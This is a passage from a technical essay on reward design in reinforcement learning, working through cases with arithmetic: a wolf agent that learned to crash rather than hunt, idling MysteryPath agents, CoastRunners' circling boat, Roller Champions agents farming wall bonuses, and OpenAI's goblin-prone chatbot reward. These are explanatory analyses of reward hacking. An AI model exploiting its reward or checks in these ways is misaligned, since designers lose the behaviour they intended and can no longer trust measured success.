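| Steps that repeated earlier text, familiar rooms | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Steps that repeated earlier text, unfamiliar rooms | 61.8% | 36.6% |

Each kind of training was run only once, so some of the gap could be luck. A longer-trained version repeated itself on 11.5% of steps, compared with 45.3% for a rival method, but the two also used different learning algorithms. On an online shopping task, the same two methods were nearly the same, at 40.8% and 43.3%.

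Penalties for repetition can also discourage sensible backtracking. *GLST* (Liang, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) penalises a walking robot for staying near places it has already visited, to stop it from stalling. The robot receives a series of goals, and a new goal may lie back the way it came, so the method keeps a separate record of visited places for each goal.

### How large the penalty should be

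Qiu (2020), in *Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm*, says that the step penalty multiplied by the maximum number of steps should not exceed the reward for reaching the goal. Even the slowest success then has a total reward of at least zero. Qiu used Unity to train 80 simulated agents to cross a square without colliding. Reaching the target earned 1 point, a collision subtracted 0.5, and an episode lasted at most 10,000 steps. The step penalty was 0.0001, so the step penalties in an episode could add up to at most 1.

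The rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out discounting. With Qiu's discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties add up to at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01, while a goal reward 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.00004. A success that slow has a negative return despite the rule. This does no harm in Qiu's task, because the agent has no better alternative. Colliding to end the episode would avoid only 0.0099 in later step penalties, far less than the collision penalty of 0.5.

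When a task can end in several ways, the test used for Basic is more exact. It multiplies the penalty by the number of extra steps the better ending takes and compares the result with the extra reward. The answer depends heavily on the length of the task. Unity's *Agents*, a guide to setting up a learner, suggests a penalty of 0.05 per step for tasks meant to be finished quickly. In Hallway, 11 extra steps at that rate would cancel the advantage of looking at the block, and guessing could easily become the best policy. The guide also warns that excessive negative rewards can prevent an agent from learning anything meaningful.

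A penalty can also be too small to have an effect. When Dupty and colleagues set it at 1/100 of the success reward, the agent did no better than with no penalty, and 1/10 made training unstable. They settled on 1/40, which would break Qiu's rule if the agent repeated itself on all 50 steps, because the penalties would total 1.25 times the success reward. It worked because an agent that keeps finding new information incurs little or no penalty.

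Qiu's rule also assumes that the agent succeeds. Early in training, an agent may reach the goal in one attempt out of ten and wander until time runs out in the other nine. With penalties that total 1 over a full episode and no discounting, its average return is between −0.9 and −0.8. Colliding at once, for −0.5, would then give a higher return than trying to reach the goal.

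## The wolf that ran into a rock: penalties that make giving up pay

In 2021, a small computer game became a running joke on the Chinese internet. Its designers had used reinforcement learning to train a wolf to hunt sheep. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 0.1 points for every second it took. If it ran into a rock, it lost 1 point and died. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into a rock.

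*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, collects reactions from people who saw their own burnout in the wolf. One person compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose their youth by the second, and the sheep to promotions that never come.

### When giving up pays

A wolf with no hope of catching the sheep can either hit the rock now or keep losing points until time runs out. If ending the episode costs P, each second costs c and T seconds remain, ending it now is better when

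P < cT

For the wolf, the crash penalty P is 1 and the time penalty c is 0.1 per second, so hitting the rock is better when more than ten seconds remain and the wolf won't catch anything. Discounting makes hitting the rock less attractive. If the wolf makes one decision per second and γ is 0.9, even an endless chase has a total discounted penalty of only 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as hitting the rock.

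Most wolves have some chance p of success. Suppose that the rock is within immediate reach, that there is no discounting, and that any catch comes in the last second, so every chase incurs the full time penalty. A chase then returns 10p − 0.1T on average, which beats the rock's −1 when

p > (0.1T − 1) / 10

A 20-second chase is worthwhile if the wolf succeeds more than 10% of the time, and a 60-second chase if it succeeds more than 50% of the time. If successful chases end halfway through on average, the thresholds fall to 9% and 38%.

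An untrained wolf that catches the sheep in one 60-second chase out of five averages a return of −4, so it does better by running into the rock. A skilled wolf that catches the sheep in 20 seconds gets a return of 8. If a catch is certain, chasing the sheep returns more than hitting the rock as long as the chase takes less than 110 seconds.

One of the designers, Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and that with more rounds the wolf eventually learned to catch the sheep. If so, this was an optimisation failure, because hunting was the best policy under the reward and the wolf had not yet found it. The evidence is only a designer's informal account, but the arithmetic supports it.

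Longer training does not reliably fix the problem, because a wolf that always heads for the rock gets no practice at hunting. A safer fix is to make the penalty for hitting the rock larger than the total time penalty, so more than 2 points in a 20-second episode or 6 in a 60-second one. Even a wolf that cannot catch the sheep would then score higher by staying alive, and catching the sheep would still be the best policy.

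### A penalty that stopped agents from trying

The wolf escaped the time penalty by ending the episode. An agent penalised for mistakes can avoid the penalty by no longer attempting the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports this behaviour in MysteryPath, a game in which an invisible path leads across a grid to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path doesn't change during an episode, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can work out the route. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, and reaching the goal earns 1 point.

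In one version of the game, each step off the path also carried a penalty of 1/128 of a point. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that this leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged, because an agent can avoid every such step. But only an agent that already knows the path can do that. Each episode has a new path, so an agent has to make some mistakes to find it, though the penalties are small compared with the reward for reaching the goal.

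The experiment compared six types of neural network, five with different forms of memory and one with none. Each type had ten training runs of 20 million steps. Some runs added one of two exploration bonuses, E3B or NovelD, which reward the agent for reaching positions unfamiliar within the episode. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Network | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
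|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every type of network fell to zero. The agents wandered among squares they had learned were safe until the 128 steps ran out. Because the penalty punished mistakes but not waiting, it caused the idling that step penalties are meant to prevent.

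This too was an optimisation failure. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet reached the goal in 58% of episodes and made about seven mistakes per episode. Under the penalised reward, that behaviour would earn about 0.58 − 7/128 = 0.53 per episode before discounting, whereas wandering safely earns 0. Unlike the wolf, these agents were unlikely to recover with more training. None of them reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they never received the reward that would have outweighed the penalties.

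A bonus could work even when it was smaller than the penalty. GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with E3B, whose bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step, and with NovelD, whose bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty. In the runs for which Malegaonkar and colleagues give timings, agents with a bonus first reached the goal within 10,000 steps. The bonuses also helped without a penalty, with GatedDeltaNet scoring 0.63 with E3B and 0.59 with NovelD, so the penalty brought no benefit.

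A similar penalty did not cause the same damage in a second game, where the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the game having no safe state where the agent avoids the penalty. However, their appendix describes an action that carries no penalty and would let the agent wait safely. A more likely explanation is that the agents regularly received the reward for success, because guessing at the junction succeeds half the time.

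### Rewards that make an agent prolong the episode

A positive reward on every step discourages an agent from ending the episode, which is the opposite effect of a step penalty. A wolf that earned 0.1 per second for staying alive would gain more from running about for 101 seconds than from catching a sheep at once. It would earn even more by waiting until the last second to catch the sheep.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in adversarial imitation learning, a method for copying an expert without a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, gives each of the learner's moves a score D between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the expert's. Two common formulas for converting this score into a reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

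In their smallest example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. A learner makes the same first move, goes back, and only then follows the expert's route to the end. Once the discriminator has adapted to this learner, the positive formula gives about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the move to the goal and almost nothing for going back. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

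- expert's route: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 = 0.77
- route with one detour: 0.30 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.30 + 0.99³ × 0.48 = 1.06

As with pacing in the two-square corridor, the learner gains by collecting the same reward twice, so this is a specification failure.

The effect can be strong enough to hide whether the agent has learned anything from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that scored every move 0.5, so the robot received the same positive reward on every step. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations, because the task mostly required staying active for longer. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

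Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. A third formula can give rewards of either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most of the rewards are negative. Like the wolf, agents then often end the episode early instead of learning to imitate the expert.

The sign matters because these methods assign zero value to everything after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also score the state after the episode ends. If the expert finishes quickly, the learner gets a reward for finishing too, so it no longer loses reward by stopping. With this change, the robot arm learned both tasks.

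Small positive rewards can also keep an agent from finishing, even when finishing is still the best policy. In another version of MysteryPath, stepping on an already visited square earned 0.1/128 of a point. An agent could collect at most 0.1 per episode this way, while reaching the goal earned 1. Even so, success rates without an exploration bonus fell to between 0.01 and 0.07.

### Charging for unfinished episodes

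Another way to discourage stalling is to penalise the agent at the time limit for the work it has left undone. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues tried this with simulated pedestrians in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They wanted the pedestrians to walk as energy-efficiently as real people, so the obvious reward was the negative of the energy used.

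In their simplest model, a typical person uses 2.23 units of energy per second while standing, and walking at v metres per second adds 1.26v². The speed that uses the least energy per metre is √(2.23 / 1.26) = 1.33 metres per second, at which a person uses twice as much energy per second as when standing. Without discounting, walking to the goal at this speed uses less energy than standing still only if the walk takes less than half the remaining time.

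Discounting favours standing still because more of its energy use comes late, as with the four-legged robot that put off its sprint. A pedestrian 10 metres from the goal with 20 seconds left uses 33.5 units of energy by walking and 44.6 by standing. With ten decisions per second and γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 23.6 for walking and 19.3 for standing, so standing still becomes the better choice.

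Kwiatkowski and colleagues proposed a non-finishing penalty equal to the energy a pedestrian would still need to reach the goal when time runs out. One version assumes the pedestrian would cover the remaining distance at the most economical speed. The other uses the pedestrian's average speed towards the goal so far, with a minimum of 0.1 metres per second. Without that minimum, a pedestrian that had barely moved would get a very large penalty, and one that had moved away from the goal would get a bonus.

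The table applies their energy formula to the same pedestrian, with discounting and no obstacles. Lower costs are better.

| Behaviour | No final penalty | Penalty at economical speed | Penalty at average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal at 1.33 m/s | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Walk at 0.4 m/s and end 2 m short | 21.1 | **22.0** | **22.7** |
| Stand still | **19.3** | 23.8 | 49.7 |

In the first version, standing still is only slightly worse than walking, because discounting reduces the final penalty to about 14% of its original size. In the second, standing still is by far the worst choice, but a slow walk that never arrives is still penalised less than a fast walk that arrives.

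Kwiatkowski and colleagues first trained 40 simulated pedestrians to cross a circle using a reward for progress towards the goal, then switched to rewards based on energy. With no final penalty and no progress reward, the pedestrians soon learned to stand still for the whole episode, even when arriving earned a one-time reward. With the economical-speed penalty and no reward for arriving, they approached the goal slowly, exploiting the lenient final penalty. With the average-speed penalty, they kept some of their ability to reach the goal but succeeded much less often than pedestrians that still received the progress reward.

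These pedestrians had already learned to reach the goal but stopped doing so, which suggests a specification failure. In a further test without discounting, the energy reward alone preserved their performance. An untrained pedestrian also faces an optimisation problem, because a failed attempt to reach the goal uses more energy than standing still.

The progress reward was more effective than either final penalty. It pays 3.35 units for each metre gained, so a pedestrian walking straight towards the goal receives a total reward per second of

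−2.23 − 1.26v² + 3.35v

This is almost exactly zero at 1.33 metres per second and negative at every other speed. Walking at that speed therefore adds almost no penalty, however long it takes, and discounting no longer changes the best speed.

Pedestrians trained on energy from the start walked if they received the progress reward and stood still if they didn't. Their average energy scores across five scenarios, where lower is better, were between 67 and 108 with the progress reward and between 451 and 463 without it. These scores include the average-speed penalty.

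Once the progress reward was in place, the final penalty had mixed results. In the two-stage training, the average-speed version improved the score from 115 to 95 where pedestrians had to pass through a narrow opening, but worsened it from 63 to 78 in a two-way corridor.

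## Blade & Soul: three fighting styles from three sets of weights

Step penalties and other style terms can also work as intended. In September 2018 the South Korean company NCSOFT matched three agents against professional players of *Blade & Soul*, its online martial-arts game. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for Real-Time Fighting Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) describe making one agent aggressive, one balanced and one defensive by changing three reward weights.

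In the game's duels, two players have three minutes to reduce each other's health to zero. If neither succeeds, the player who has dealt more damage wins. The agents make a decision every tenth of a second, so a full match lasts 1,800 steps.

### The rewards

All three agents shared a base reward of +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus, at every step, the change in their own health minus the change in the opponent's, with health running from 0 to 10. Without discounting, the health rewards add up to the final health margin, so an agent that knocks out its opponent with 4 points of health left has a return of 10 + 4 = 14. The margin resembles the potential in Generals.io, except that it remains part of the return when the fight ends. Oh and colleagues intended it to remain, because they considered a win by a larger margin a better performance.

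The styles came from three further settings:

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |

With a health ratio of 6:4, trading blows gives a net reward only if the opponent loses more than 1.5 times as much health as the agent. The distance penalty grows with the gap between the fighters. Oh and colleagues give no unit for that gap, so the penalty's size is hard to compare with the others.

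The time penalty is easier to set beside the reward for winning. The discount factor was 0.995.

| | Without discounting | Discounted to the start of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive agent's time penalty, full match | 14.4 | 1.60 |
| Balanced agent's time penalty, full match | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| Reward for winning at the time limit | 10 | 0.001 |
| Reward for winning after 66.6 seconds | 10 | 0.36 |

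Without discounting, the aggressive agent's time penalties over a full match would add up to more than the 10-point penalty for losing, so it could gain by giving up, as the wolf did. With discounting, the remaining time penalties never total more than 1.60, which is too little to outweigh the penalty for losing.

The discount factor of 0.995, which Oh and colleagues describe as close to 1, halves the value of a reward for every 14 seconds of delay. At the start of a match, a win on time is therefore worth almost nothing to the agent, and health changes and penalties dominate. Ten seconds before the end, the same win is worth about 6.

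The agents also had trouble learning to move, because each movement decision lasted only a tenth of a second and barely shifted the character. An untrained agent moving at random stayed near where it started and learned nothing about movement. Oh and colleagues made each movement decision last a full second, after which the agents learned to approach and retreat. This solved an optimisation problem without changing the reward, and without it the distance penalty would have had little effect.

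### Whether the weights produced the styles

The aggressive agent's matches lasted 66.6 seconds on average, the balanced agent's 91.7 and the defensive agent's 179.9, against a limit of 180. The defensive agent had no time penalty, and its matches nearly always lasted until time ran out, when it could win by having dealt more damage.

The missing time penalty may not be the only reason, because the defensive agent's other two settings also favoured caution. Oh and colleagues also don't say which opponents the agents fought in these matches, and a fight between two defensive agents would take longer than one between a defensive agent and an attacker.

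Other fighting-game projects use similar terms. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) describes FightLadder, a set of five classic fighting games for testing agents. Its reward multiplies damage dealt by a weight that controls aggressiveness. In three of the games the weight is 3, so an exchange can yield a positive reward even if the agent loses more than twice as much health as its opponent. In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined rewards for distance, match length, special moves and more to train a range of opponents for *Street Fighter II*. Their defensive agent kept further away and fired slightly more projectiles than one trained on health alone.

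Hand-written rewards do not always produce distinct styles, however. Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, wrote three rewards for another fighting game. All three gave 1,000 points for a win and subtracted 1 point per step. The "aggressive" reward added 100 for dealing damage, the "balanced" one also subtracted 50 for taking damage, and the "counter" one added 100 only for hitting an opponent in the middle of a move. The agents all converged on much the same plan of opening with uppercuts and then throwing projectiles.

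One likely reason is that these agents trained against an opponent that acted at random, so a single crude plan could satisfy all three rewards. The terms were also closer in meaning than NCSOFT's, since each rewarded landing hits, whereas NCSOFT's terms directly affected how long the agent fought and how close it stood. Halina and Guzdial dropped the step penalty for their own method, which rewards agents for acting differently from one another, so that winning on time remained a possible strategy.

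### Training the styles against one another

Lee Kyung-jong, who heads one of NCSOFT's research centres, recalled in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Character That Analyzes User Behavior to Change Strategy* that the company had already seen an agent trained against rule-based opponents fail to cope with humans who fought in other ways. Ordinary self-play, in which an agent fights its earlier versions, adds some variety, but those versions may all fight alike.

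Oh and colleagues trained the three styles side by side with a shared pool of opponents. Each agent regularly added a copy of its current network to the pool, and all three drew opponents from it. The aggressive agent could therefore practise against defensive opponents while its own reward kept it aggressive. Each style still needed its own network, whereas in later games a single network played many styles.

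To measure the effect of the pool, Oh and colleagues trained three more agents on the same style rewards, but gave each a pool of only its own earlier versions. All six trained for about six days. Each agent then played 7,000 games against separately trained agents of the other two styles, none of which it had faced before. The table gives the share of games won.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
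|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 64.8% | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| Separate pools | 64.7% | 72.1% | 56.5% |

The shared pool helped the defensive agent most and the aggressive agent hardly at all. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that always attacks forces every opponent into the same kind of fight, so it gains little from facing different styles. By the same reasoning, a defensive agent that practises only against defensive opponents rarely learns to handle an attack.

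The three shared-pool agents also beat a baseline agent trained by ordinary self-play on the base reward alone. Over 1,000 games each, the aggressive agent won 59.5%, the balanced one 63.8% and the defensive one 63.2%. The style terms evidently did not ruin the agents' play, but we can't tell from this comparison whether they improved it, because the baseline lacked both the style terms and the varied opponents, and either could explain the gap. Testing the separate-pool agents against the baseline would have helped to separate the two effects, but Oh and colleagues report no such test.

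### Styles as training material

In later work, researchers trained agents on altered rewards mainly to find new strategies and to provide practice partners. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a game called stag hunt. Two hunters each choose a stag or a hare. They get 4 points each if both choose the stag and 1 each if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose the hare gets 3 and the other loses 10.

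Two learners that both choose the hare are stuck, because either would lose by switching alone. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often policy-gradient learners with random starting policies find the better outcome. With these payoffs, the bound is about 16%. They instead train on several sets of random payoffs, then try the resulting policies in the original game. With ten sets, the chance that at least one produces the stag outcome is above 99%. In larger games they randomise the weights of the reward terms instead, then train a new agent against the varied opponents this produces.

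The method also helps agents work with people. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In one kitchen, onion soup was the efficient choice, so every partner trained on the game's own reward cooked only onions. An agent trained with those partners ignored a human who wanted to cook tomatoes, and spoiled the soup by adding onions.

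Yu and colleagues instead trained partners with random reward weights on events such as picking up an ingredient, and some of these partners came to favour tomatoes. The agent that practised with them scored higher with real people than agents trained by earlier methods, and people rated it the most helpful. Only the partners were trained with the random terms. The final agent trained on the game's own reward, so it benefited from the partners' variety without having to adopt a particular style itself.

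Variety also takes up training time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training a card-game agent against its current policy with training it against a pool of its earlier versions. With a limited training budget, the pool produced slightly worse players, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points for one learning method. However, the opponents in the pool were not deliberately given different styles.

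### Against professional players

Before the 2018 championship, two former world champions tested the NCSOFT agents. Three other professionals then played them on stage. The table gives the agents' wins first.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| Second tester | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 |
| Championship | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | **11–1** | 5–7 | 5–5 |

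Overall, the agents won 21 of 34 games (62%). *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives 62% as the championship result, but that figure includes the earlier tests. On stage, the agents won three games and lost four, as Chung and Rho also report in *Reinforcement Learning in Action*.

Oh and colleagues tried to make the fights fair. They delayed the agents' actions by 230 milliseconds on average, to match a professional's reaction time, and gave both sides the same type of character with the same skills.

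If the three agents had been equally strong against people and every game independent, the aggressive agent would have won at least 11 of its 12 games less than 1% of the time. But the games were not independent, because the same two testers played 27 of the 34. The testers also chose how many games to play against each agent, and stopping after a first win or several defeats distorts the score. On stage, each style faced a different professional. According to *NCSOFT dives deep into AI technology* (Baek, 2018), the aggressive agent beat Choi Sung-jin, while the other two lost to Nicholas Parkinson and Haoran Shen.

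### No single strongest style

The aggressive agent had the best record against people, 11–1, and the worst against the baseline. Its last place against the baseline is weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap like its 4.3 points from the balanced agent about one time in twenty. Still, the baseline results would not have led anyone to expect its record against people.

The testers' explanation was that people need breaks between exchanges to take stock and plan, and the aggressive agent gave them none. The baseline agent needs no breaks, so constant pressure has no such advantage against it. The 230-millisecond delay equalised reaction times but did not offset human fatigue or the need to think. Playing a close-range character may also have helped the aggressive agent. Wang and colleagues found that their *Street Fighter II* agents were strong at close range, which they attribute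 partly to fast reactions and inputs, but struggled against opponents who relied on projectiles.

An optimal policy in a two-player game therefore depends on the opponent as well as the reward. Oh and colleagues formalise this by treating a fixed opponent as part of the environment. Changing the opponent changes the environment, and so may change the best policy.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the effect. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round, while choosing evenly among the three moves averages 0. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, always playing paper loses every round, while even play still averages 0. Even play is the safest choice against an unknown opponent, but other strategies score higher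 against either of these two.

Halina and Guzdial's tournament has the same pattern. Their "Rushdown" agent beat their "Sweeper" agent 4–1 with five draws. Yet Sweeper beat the aggressive agent 9–1 and the counter agent 10–0, while Rushdown only tied both. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a more extreme case in the board game Go. An agent trained specifically to defeat a superhuman program did so but lost to a novice, and it ranked at about a novice's level over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

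Style may matter less as players improve. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that in games people enjoy, middling levels of skill have many styles of similar overall strength that counter one another, and the very top has few. They found this pattern in nine games. If *Blade & Soul* has it too, the wide gap between 11–1 and 5–7 suggests that the agents, the professionals or both were well short of the best possible play.

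## Roller Champions: style bonuses that displaced scoring

NCSOFT's style terms changed how its agents fought, but the agents still tried to win. Two years after those matches, designers at the games company Ubisoft added style bonuses to a sports game, and their agents stopped scoring (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*).

*Roller Champions* is a skating game for two teams of three in an oval arena. A team opens the goal by carrying the ball through a series of checkpoints in order. It can then score, or skate further laps to make the goal worth more points, but a single mistake can erase all its progress. Ubisoft wanted agents that could replace players who disconnected, so the agents had to be fun to play with as well as competent.

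The agents earned a reward of 2 for each point scored. Because goals were rare at first, they also earned 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint they passed, so the third was worth 0.15. The designers wanted more passing and more skating on the arena's walls, so they tried a bonus for each. The wall bonus rose with the skater's height to a maximum of 0.003, and only a player who was carrying the ball and not in the air could earn it.

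With either bonus, the agents quickly unlearned scoring and collected the bonus instead. Judged by the reward they earned, training had succeeded.

### How 0.003 can outweigh 2

An agent at the top of the wall needs about 667 rewarded steps (2 / 0.003) to earn as much as it does from scoring one point. It can collect the wall bonus on every step, but Iskander and colleagues ended each training episode at the first goal, so an agent could score only once and lost all later bonuses when it did.

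The comparison depends on the discount factor and on whether the agents received the bonus at every decision or at every game update, neither of which is reported. The agents made one decision every 15 updates. At Unity's default rate of 50 updates per second, 667 decisions take 200 seconds, while 667 updates take 13.

Suppose a practised team needs 50 decisions, or 15 seconds, to score a point. Ignoring checkpoint rewards, the table compares scoring that point with staying at the top of the wall forever.

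| | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One point after 50 decisions | 1.21 | 1.90 |
| Wall for ever, bonus per decision | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Wall for ever, bonus per update | 4.50 | 45.00 |

Scoring is the better policy only with the lower discount factor and a bonus per decision. In the other three cases, using the wall yields a higher return, which would make this a specification failure. The agents' behaviour also suggests this, since they had already learned to score and gave it up, like the simulated pedestrians that stopped walking.

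Discounting shrinks later bonuses as well as the reward for a distant goal. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus at every decision, staying on the wall is worth more than a guaranteed point only if that point is at least 189 decisions away.

An attempt to score, however, can fail at any checkpoint. In the same case, a team that is 50 decisions from scoring and succeeds with probability p can expect 1.21p from one attempt. If p is below about 25%, the wall bonus is worth more. A beginner could therefore settle for the wall bonus even under a reward that favours scoring, which would be an optimisation failure. The wall bonus is also easier to learn from, because it immediately follows the action that earned it, whereas a goal follows dozens of decisions by three teammates.

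A cap on the total bonus would have removed the incentive to circle. With a limit of 0.15 per episode, an agent would still gain by taking a high route to the goal, but it would gain nothing by staying on the wall after reaching the limit. Letting play continue after a goal could also have helped. A team that scores every 50 decisions earns 0.04 per decision, which is 13 times the maximum wall bonus if that bonus is given once per decision. A potential-based bonus would also have removed the incentive to circle, but it would not have created a lasting preference for the wall.

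Iskander and colleagues dropped both bonuses, and the agents still learned to pass and to skate on walls, which they used to avoid opponents. In one common move, a player carried the ball through two checkpoints and passed to a teammate waiting at the third. When an opponent blocked the direct line, the ball carrier sometimes threw the ball off the wall to a teammate instead of using the game's pass action, so a bonus for that action would not have rewarded the throw.

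This kind of coordination appeared after about 30 million training steps, or 30 hours. Passing and wall skating were means to winning, like captures in Sutton and Barto's chess example, and the reward for winning was enough for the agents to learn them.

### The same failure in other games

The best-known precursor is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. No boat could score as much by completing the course normally, so this was a specification failure. OpenAI had assumed that the game's own score would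 reflect success in the race, and had not added a style bonus.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases. In a combat test based on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and attacked again instead of killing the units. Dharna and colleagues argue that designers have to judge a reward together with the environment.

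Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify two conditions that make rewarding an intermediate step dangerous: the agent can reach the real goal only rarely, and it can return to the intermediate step freely. If the goal is worth 20 and the designer assigns 1 to the step before it, an agent that stays on that step earns 1 per move. An agent that keeps going back and forth to the goal earns 21 per round trip, so staying earns more if the trip takes more than 21 moves. In their example, the true reward for the step before the goal is −1 per move, so staying there is the worst possible policy. *Roller Champions* meets both conditions, since a team can score only once per episode but can use the wall at any time.

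Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran into the same problem in *Beyond Partner Diversity* when they tested a bonus for handoffs in a three-cook version of *Overcooked*. The cooks earned it whenever one put an item down and another soon picked it up. With the bonus, the average score over 12 training runs per kitchen fell from 105.1 to 48.0 in one kitchen and from 176.7 to 107.7 in another.

Results varied widely between runs. Some teams passed items back and forth without making progress on the soup, while others largely ignored the bonus. Sheng and Paleja attribute the endless swapping to local optima, which would make it an optimisation failure. The variation alone doesn't prove this, because results might also vary if swapping were the best policy and some runs failed to find it.

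Style rewards for chatbots can also produce narrower behaviour than the designer wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in goblin metaphors to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality. The models still answered questions, but they had learned to mention goblins as part of being playful.

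### A penalty tied to the score

Ubisoft's designers did get distinct styles from a different reward term. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty equal to that reward times a fixed multiplier. Iskander and colleagues compared three settings of the multiplier.

| Multiplier | Style of play | Risk worth taking for an extra lap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious, with no attempts at multi-point goals | up to 33% |
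| 0.5 | Balanced, with frequent attempts at multi-point goals and strong defence | up to 40% |
| 0 | Attacking, with multi-point goals learned early and good defence learned late | up to 50% |

The last column comes from a simplified example. A team can score one point now, for a reward of 2, or skate another lap to make the goal worth two points, for a reward of 4. With probability q it loses the ball on that lap and the opponents score one point. If the multiplier is m, the extra lap has an expected return of

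4(1 − q) − 2mq

This exceeds 2 when q is below 1 / (2 + m). A larger multiplier therefore makes the team less willing to risk the ball, as the designers saw.

The term worked because a team could not exploit it by repeating an irrelevant move. A team could reduce the penalty only by stopping its opponents from reaching checkpoints and scoring, which also helps it win the game. A team that held the ball forever would avoid the penalty but give up the reward for scoring.

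This connection to the score did not prevent every failure. At first, the agents could choose impossible actions, such as passing without the ball. While they could, training with penalties was unstable and eventually produced agents that did nothing, much as the penalised agents in MysteryPath stopped looking for the path. The designers fixed this by blocking impossible actions. Without a penalty, opposing teams had less reason to resist each other and could learn to cooperate. Iskander and colleagues found that self-play helped prevent this.

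The multiplier can shift the balance between attack and defence, but designers cannot use it to encourage wall skating specifically. The agents could not see the score or the time remaining, so they could not become more cautious when ahead. The evidence for the three styles consists of a graph of points scored and the designers' own observations of play.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect in a simulator of eleven-a-side football. In one setup, agents that earned 1 for scoring and lost 1 for conceding failed to learn to beat the simulator's built-in team. They succeeded when the penalty for conceding was reduced to 0.2. The full penalty may have made training unstable, or all-out attack may have worked well against that opponent. Song and colleagues tested the change on a single random seed that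 had failed before, so the result may not be general.

### Getting a team to pass

Song and colleagues also tried to encourage passing directly. Rewarding passes produced more of them, but most were unnecessary and easily lost the ball. Penalising lost balls then discouraged passing altogether. They report this from experience, without figures, and say that a good balance between the two terms was hard to find.

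Simple arithmetic helps explain the difficulty. Suppose a completed pass earns b, a lost ball costs t, and a pass succeeds with probability c. Passing then adds

cb − (1 − c)t

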